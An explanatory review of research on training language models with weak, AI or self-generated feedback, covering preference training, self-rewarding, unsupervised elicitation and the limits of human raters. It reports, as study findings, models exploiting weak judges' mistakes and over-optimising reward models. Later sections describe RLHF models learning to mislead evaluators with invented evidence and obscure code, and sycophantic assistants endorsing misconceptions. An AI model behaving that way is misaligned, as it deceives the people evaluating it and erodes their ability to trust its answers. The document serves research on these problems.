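A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues illustrates the reason. They counted the bold headings in a small model's answers, which averaged 5.9. Training the model to copy answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it about where it started. The model had learned the direction of the difference and continued past the examples. The pairs didn't indicate where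 to stop, so the experiment could also serve as an example of over-optimisation.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for a very simple classifier, where improvement is easier to picture as a direction than it is for answers to mathematics questions. The classifier sorts points into two groups, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Preference training moves the student classifier along the difference between the stronger teacher's direction and the weaker teacher's. Because the stronger teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, this difference also points towards the correct direction, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student.

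The gain can be tiny, however. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. If all three make unrelated mistakes, the geometry implies that the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, after which the teachers' mistakes outweigh the benefit. If the two teachers make the same kind of mistake, most of it cancels out in the difference between them, and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason why pairs of models from the same family work well, although a language model is much more complicated than this classifier.

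Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs that matched answers from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters against answers from versions with 32 or 14 billion. Both answers in such a pair are much better than Tülu's own, so it may have learned to avoid good behaviour in the rejected answers.

### When the comparisons are unreliable

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. To weaken both kinds of training data that people normally supply, they had small models write the demonstrations and judge which of two answers was better. They used this data to train models with 7 or 70 billion parameters on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

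Students trained to copy the unreliable demonstrations became more accurate than the small models that had written them. Preference training with Direct Preference Optimization, on pairs of each student's own answers, then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the student worse.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps explain this. With a weak penalty, the student learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented that, but it also kept the student too close to the starting model to unlearn the many mistakes it had copied from the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the judge with one that knew the correct answers, a weak penalty worked best and preference training did improve the student.

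Ye and colleagues propose using the same unreliable comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead, which they call iterative label refinement. Each round works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it didn't see, so that it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
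4. Replace the demonstration if the rater prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the data per round.
5. Train a fresh student on the repaired data.

An invented example shows how a mediocre rater can be good enough. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations and 40% of the new answers are right, independently of each other. Then both are right 12% of the time, and exactly one is right 46% of the time. A rater who picks the right one in 65% of those cases ends up with a right answer to 0.12 + 0.65 × 0.46, or 42%, of the compared questions, which is more than either the demonstrations or the new answers get right alone.

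In the experiments, refinement beat preference training on all three tasks. It needed the rater's opinion, because accepting new answers without it made the student worse. Training a fresh student each time also keeps it from directly inheriting the previous student's mistakes. But a convincing wrong answer can still replace a correct demonstration, and the experiments with small models ran for only about six rounds, so refinement might also start to do harm if run long enough.

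The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues used poor answers but fairly good comparisons. They labeled the larger model's answer as the better one, which matched GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs, and when they reversed the labels in one experiment, the student got worse. Ye and colleagues used poor comparisons, and preference training worked again once they supplied good ones. Together, the results suggest that preference training can work even when raters or demonstrators are bad at the task, but works less well when raters are bad at judging answers.

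The choice of pairs probably mattered too. Answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and one half its size often differ in obvious ways. Two answers from the same student are closer in quality, so a weak judge is more likely to choose the wrong one.

A third study complicates this account. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, also combined a weak judge with Direct Preference Optimization, and it worked well. They trained models with as few as 125 million parameters on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset and had them label the rest. A larger model trained on only the most confident 30% of those labels did better than one trained on people's labels for all the same data. Their final method keeps every pair but gives it a weight of

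weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

where P is the probability that the weak model gives to its own choice. A pair it is 55% sure of gets a weight of 0.1, and one it is 95% sure of gets 0.9.

The results may differ because Ye and colleagues' preference training didn't leave out or play down the doubtful pairs. But the tests also differed. Ye and colleagues could check their mathematics answers and database queries against correct results, while Afzali and colleagues had another reward model score the outputs, and that model may favor the same kinds of output as the judge. Afzali and colleagues' result also doesn't show that a tiny model judges better than people in general. Their tiny model had learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons, and training on that many can average out some of the raters' random errors.

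### How much a small model resembles a human rater

Nearly all these experiments use a small model in place of human raters, and some differences between the two make the results look too optimistic. A large model is probably very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, because it was pretrained on a huge amount of human writing. It had no such training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues regard this difference as one of the main weaknesses of their experiments. The test in which the student could read the supervisor's opinion in the question gives an idea of how bad the results could get.

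The large models' training data also included human-level answers to many of the test tasks, such as simple science questions. It doesn't include work beyond human level, so that skill may be harder to bring out. One experiment partly addresses this problem by using a student image model trained on unlabeled pictures. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of about 0.4. This shows that weak labels can bring out a skill even if the student's earlier training data didn't demonstrate it, at least when the skill is naming what is in a photo.

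Human raters may also judge easy cases well but hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved at easy and medium puzzles but not at the hardest ones, where they sometimes did slightly worse. But on language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on examples of all difficulties.

People have other advantages over a small model. They know what they want, and they can take longer over a judgement, look something up or ask a colleague, while a small model judges everything immediately and with the same limited ability.

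Ye and colleagues ran one experiment with human raters. They gave paid workers one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest. Another worker later replaced this description with a model's correct explanation. Refinement again beat preference training, which improved the student at first and then levelled off.

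However, preference training did better with these workers than with the small judge. The results looked most like those from the earlier tests with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Even in a hurry, people could usually tell which answer was better, so the time limit had damaged their writing more than their judging. A time limit also differs from ignorance, because a worker with another ten minutes could have looked up random forests. Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test in which third-graders label data for the strongest models.

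## Can models improve by rating themselves?

The full argument for a ceiling also assumes that only human raters can score outputs. Proof checkers and unit tests can score some outputs, but they can't grade a summary or a piece of advice. A language model can, and it can also rate its own outputs. Yang and colleagues consider self-rating promising because a model that has caught up with its supervisors may not learn much more from their feedback.

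### AI ratings in place of human ones

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons. Anthropic tried it in 2022 with a mixture of human and AI ratings. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of rating directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. A large model read two answers and estimated the probability that each was better. The order of the answers affected its choice, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one copy of a much smaller model on these ratings and another on human ratings, and people judged the outcome.

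| Measure | Trained on human ratings | Trained on AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred the trained model to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: the same measure | 64% | 63% |
| Share of answers that people judged harmless (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to be significant, and the AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. But people judged all the results, so the experiment can't show whether the AI ratings were more accurate.

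A large model rating a small one's answers is more like teaching than self-improvement. When Lee and colleagues had the small model rate summaries instead, its choices matched people's on 63% of pairs, compared with 78% for the large model. Yet 68% of the time, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model, nearly as often as with the large rater. This makes sense if many of the small model's mistakes were random and cancelled out in training. In the strictest test, on helpful conversation, training started from the same model that scored the answers from 1 to 10. People preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

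### Training the judge as well

The judge in RLAIF normally stays the same while the model it judges improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve too, because they think superhuman models will need superhuman feedback. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote the grading examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

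In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and graded each answer out of five, giving one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, then trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. The new model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

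| Measure | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model got better at both writing and judging, but most of the improvement in judging came from people, whose grading examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added only three more points.

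The win rates also warrant some caution. Another language model, GPT-4, picked the winners, and the answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Longer answers tend to get higher ratings. But Yuan and colleagues saw the same trend when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which.

The model hardly improved at mathematics. It did slightly better on one set of harder questions that included maths and coding, and slightly worse on school maths. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suspect their training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew, and expect the improvement to level off.

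### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tried to train a model without human labels. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), needs a pretrained model and a list of claims that may be true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B". ICM searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. The researchers then train the model on those labels.

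The search tries to maximise a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of claims with their current labels. To calculate P(D), the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims and labels, and takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms, so it would be 0 if the model predicted every label with certainty. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, usually 50, sets the relative weight of P(D) and I(D).

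Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once for each claim in the pair.

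| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labels in the first row easily beat their opposites, because the model learned in pretraining what "harmless" means. But they lose to calling everything true, which is very easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions is too small to prevent this, and Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

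1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it whichever label the model finds likelier in view of the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only some of the time.
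5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes going back to claims that already have labels.

Occasionally accepting a change that lowers the score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. The chance of accepting such a change is exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the starting temperature of 10, and less than 1% at a temperature of 1. Making all the initial labels wrong reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

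### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models. Each figure in the table is the model's accuracy on new examples after training on labels from the source named at the top of the column.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
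| Which chat answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The pretrained models did little better than chance on the first three tasks when simply asked, so ICM had brought out a lot of hidden skill. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments with the correct labels deleted from the files. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

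In the third row, the human training labels came from one rater per pair, but the test used the majority vote of four people. So a model trained without human ratings predicted the majority's choice slightly better than one trained on individual raters' choices. This doesn't show that it recognised helpful answers better than the majority did, since the majority's choice counted as correct.

Answers to the blog task can be checked independently, because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study a skill at which pretrained models are far better than people, not to improve gender guessing. Five native speakers with plenty of reading and writing experience were right on 60% of the test pairs. ICM reached 80%, which matched training on correct labels.

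Prompting the model with human labels brought out much less of its skill. There were only 48 labelled examples, and only 53.8% of the labels were right. If the mistakes were random, each label carries about 0.004 bits of information about the truth, so all 48 together carry less than a single label known to be correct. Thousands of equally inaccurate labels might have worked better.

The comparison shows that a model can be far better than people at a task and that developers can draw out this skill without asking anyone to rate its answers. However, the five annotators weren't experts at guessing gender, which people rarely have reason to practise.

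Models also did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. Wen and colleagues think this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own concept of the task.

### An assistant trained without human ratings

The most ambitious test used Claude 4 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. ICM labelled which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels of the kind Anthropic used for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

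The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, perhaps because the human labels for those two subjects were especially good.

However, another reward model, built for production use on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants. Its high scores are weaker evidence than working code or correct answers would be, and it may miss the same flaws as the reward models used in training.

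On a standard benchmark for reward models, the model trained with ICM was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was largest on two difficult sets of questions, where most of the reward models Wen and colleagues tested were close to guessing but the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did better than training on only 512 human-labelled pairs. The human raters therefore still supplied information that the model couldn't supply for itself, but it took many labels to do so.

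### What people still have to specify

ICM did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, asked the model which of two poems was better, and compared its answers with this invented preference. The model's concept of a good poem has little to do with the sun, though a hundred labelled examples would probably have revealed the rule.

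*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both the successes and this failure. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as versions of the same search for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Pretraining provides the prior, which is what a learner expects before it sees any labels. Such a search can find a concept that is prominent in the prior, such as mathematical correctness, but it can't identify which of several concepts the developer cares about unless the task description makes that clear.

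People therefore still have to write the description, choose the rule about contradictions, and check that the model is doing the task they intended.

### When something stands out more than the truth

The poems suggest that a search for coherent labels can miss what people want, and it might also settle on something else without anyone noticing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One method they tested was a simpler relative of ICM, though not ICM itself, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels as a guide for labelling them again. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes this method as often about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute. Other methods looked for a direction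 in the model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones, either without labels or with labels from an easier task.

In the first challenge, the researchers took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how much the distracting feature stands out to the model.

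Naturally occurring features could be worse. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Only the group of methods that combined many directions in the activations avoided this, and it made a similar mistake on another dataset, where the models confused sexually explicit comments with toxic ones.

The second challenge was unbalanced data. A company that wants to detect malicious computer commands may have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method without labels got above 75%. A method trained on labels from the easy task of comparing numbers reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter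 model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But unbalanced data didn't always hurt. On maths problems, some methods did as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong.

Finally, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer that a model could know. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident in both. The repeated self-labelling method ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

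Combining methods helped in some cases, but no method or combination worked reliably on all three challenges. The tests used Llama models from 2024 and left out methods that retrain the whole model, so a current model with the full version of ICM might do better. Some of the datasets were artificial. Whatever the exact figures, the main worry is that these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, which is also where it is hard to notice that a model has learned to detect political leaning instead of truth. Raters who share a misconception cause the same problem, but other people can ask them for their reasons.

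### Why self-training levels off

Even if a developer avoids these traps and the model's judgements are good, the model can't keep improving forever by this method, because training on its own output gives it no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that such training works because a model can contain knowledge that it has trouble using, and self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach. They call this process sharpening.

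A model can fail to give the answer it rates as most probable. Suppose each answer has two words. The model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three second words, so each answer starting with "A" has a probability of 20%. It starts with "B" the other 40% of the time and then adds the same second word 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. If the model picks the most likely word at each step, it starts with "A" and gives an answer with a probability of only 20%. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers would identify the 36% answer, and training on that answer would teach the model to give it directly.

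This is a form of the generation-verification gap, because the model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer may require a very long search. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues generated 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often worked better than choosing the most likely word at each step.

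If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, and β is the usual penalty for drift, the best response to the reward is

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β at 0.25, training raises each probability to the fifth power, and after rescaling they are 92%, 7% and 1%. The model's accuracy rises from 50% to 92% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 7% if the second is. Either way, there is little room left for further sharpening.

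The model also has to produce a good answer before it can learn from it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the best answer. An answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts takes about 1,000 attempts to find, and sampling can't find an answer with zero probability. They also show that deliberately exploring unusual answers can reduce the number of samples needed, but only under further assumptions.

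### Knights and knaves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how close self-training comes to training on correct answers. They used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is who from what they say, and puzzles with more people are harder.

Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. The researchers discarded solutions if the model's verdicts on them were too divided, and used the rest for preference training. They trained the model mostly on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight.

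| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round on the model's own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 44.8% |
| Correct answers on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 53.3% |

The first round added almost 10 points, the second less than 3 and the third less than 1. Song and colleagues saw a similar levelling off with school maths. These figures are for the best of several settings, so a developer without correct answers to help choose the setting might have done slightly worse. The best self-trained model closed 62% of the gap to the model trained on correct answers.

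Self-training raised the share of puzzles that the model solved in a single attempt, but barely changed the share that it solved at least once in 32 attempts. As expected from sharpening, the model became more likely to give solutions it could already find, but learned to solve few new puzzles.

A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, did much better. It criticised its own solutions, revised them, and trained on pairs of rejected and accepted versions. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when trained on correct answers. But the 53.6% came after only one round of training on correct answers, and a second round, on harder puzzles, had added almost 7 points for the smaller model. A model with 1 billion parameters hardly improved, because its judgements were too unreliable.

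Outside the puzzles, the gains were small. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on one maths test and 2.9 on another after training on its own verdicts about more open-ended problems. Qi and colleagues think it struggled to tell correct solutions from plausible but flawed ones.

### Predicting the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling off with a pair of equations. They compare a model's ordinary answer with the answer it selects from several attempts. For each kind of answer, they measure uncertainty, which is lower when the model finds the answer more probable. If S is the uncertainty of ordinary answers, V is that of selected answers, and G = S − V is the gap, then

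dS/dt = −α(kG − b) and dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. A large gap makes both kinds of answer improve quickly. Ordinary answers improve faster (α is larger than β), so the gap shrinks and progress slows down:

G(t) = G_end + (G_start − G_end) × exp(−k(α − β)t)

In one experiment with a small model, the estimated rate k(α − β) was 0.244 per pass through the training data. At that rate, each pass closes about 22% of the remaining distance to the limit, and ten passes close about 91% of the initial distance.

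The curves fit the measured uncertainty well and may help a developer decide when to stop. But many processes that level off would fit a curve of this shape, so the fit is only weak evidence that the gap causes the improvement. Lower uncertainty also doesn't always mean higher accuracy, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. In these experiments, though, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with one small model improving from 30% to 45% on a set of maths problems.

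### Adding outside feedback

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On the harder of two sets of maths problems, a small Llama model scored 49% with self-training alone and between 51% and 53% with DeepSeek-V3's answers added. On school maths, the added answers didn't improve the model's score. Self-training had already brought it to 89%, and DeepSeek-V3 itself scored only 91%. Whether the outside answers were added early or late in training made little difference.

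Qi and colleagues found that correct answers were most useful on the harder puzzles. When their 4-billion-parameter model trained on correct answers to easy puzzles and its own ratings on harder ones, it reached 48.0% at best. When the two were swapped, it reached 53.3%, the same as when it trained on correct answers to both. In this case, the model's own ratings could replace outside feedback on the easy puzzles, but not on the harder ones.

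## Where have raters' mistakes held models back?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and the models learned to copy. Labelers chose the best of four summaries, and each main model was trained on 60,000 such choices. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text, copied unchanged, to the models' summaries.

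### Labelers who liked copying

The labelers' preference for copying was partly sensible. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model for accuracy. The copying model got 26 right, while a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries got 8 and made mistakes such as swapping people's names.

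But the labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers mainly looked for copying because it was quick to check. On Reddit posts, labelers picked the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 60% agreement among the researchers themselves. Quality control was hard because the labelers' choices fed into the reward model during training, so the model might already have learned from a careless labeler by the time anyone noticed.

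The following year, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, changed the rating process. They sent out comparisons in large batches, gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. They also kept checking how often labelers agreed with the researchers, which can reveal a shortcut all the labelers use.

The changes seem to have worked. In 2019, labelers preferred the copied opening of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but the better-trained labelers in the second experiment gave copied openings poor ratings. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the second experiment left out posts with very short or very long human summaries, which may have raised the quality of the remaining summaries. The second experiment also started preference training from a model that had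 already learned to imitate human summaries. In 2019, that step alone had cut copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, although the labelers liked the results less.

Even the better-trained labelers preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed with them. So part of what looked like a mistake in 2019 may have been a fair judgment that the human-written summaries were weak.

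### Training too hard against a reward model

Better labelers didn't prevent over-optimisation, which is training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and had labelers compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains but the labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, people were less likely to prefer summaries with higher scores.

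The raters could tell that these summaries were bad. The error came from the reward model, probably because it had been trained on comparisons of fairly ordinary summaries and was now scoring strange ones. New comparisons can correct such errors, as they did for the Atari agents that found loopholes. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE instead of the reward model, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. ROUGE is a standard formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one.

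The reward model also exaggerated the raters' tendency to prefer longer summaries. Overall, the larger reward model preferred summaries that labelers had improved with small edits almost as often as other people did. But when the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% of the time. It had probably learned that longer summaries tend to win and applied that rule where it didn't hold. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger summarization model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only imitated the posters.

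### Wrong answers that win approval

Mistakes that raters don't notice are a bigger problem, because collecting more of their ratings won't correct them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose answers they could check. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote solutions to difficult coding problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

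The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. Each reader had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Each student had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged the answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them.

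The researchers did not train the models on these evaluators' verdicts. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate human raters, because students in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

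| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models gave hardly any more correct answers, but the evaluators approved more of their answers. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later mistakes were more convincing.

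The evaluators were still trying, as students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so students who couldn't follow it had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

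Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards contributed to the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't make models misleading by itself.

### The missing story text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them off after a few hundred. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's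 argument, without any of the passage.

A model can hardly learn to answer correctly if the relevant text is missing and its reward doesn't depend on that text, but it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. This time both the model and the reward model could read the whole story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

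It is less clear which change made the difference. In another run, Chandna and colleagues removed the story text again but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the story to improve. But when they ran the original code, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, and this time it didn't. They attribute the earlier pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run doesn't support that. The newer model or the reasoning step may also have helped.

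The original authors reply that they limited the information deliberately. They say common training software shortens inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices, and that the human judges in the earlier study that inspired the design had other help checking arguments. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the experiment's own evaluation, in which evaluators had only three minutes but could look at the passage.

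The human results are still valid measurements, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. People with the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers after the model's training. This is good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate if its reward model can't check the facts. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, because a developer would normally give the reward model the passage.

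The programming result is more reliable, although the training program cut off about a third of the problems and its limit on solution length may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues disclosed the reward's main weakness, which was that it checked only two easy tests. Their result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that lightly restrained models learned to exploit the mistakes of unreliable judges on mathematics and database queries. However, nobody has rerun the programming experiment with its flaws fixed.

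### Flattery and paid raters

Preference training may also teach models to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answer.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons by crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer they chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.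 Crowdworkers also favoured more truthful answers, other things being equal.

Another experiment tested how well people resist a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote 4,096 replies agreeing with it, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, then compared this reply with one that explained the truth. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

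The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI ratings, had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the flattering reply over the explanation 45% of the time. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to flatter, the chosen replies still endorsed about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

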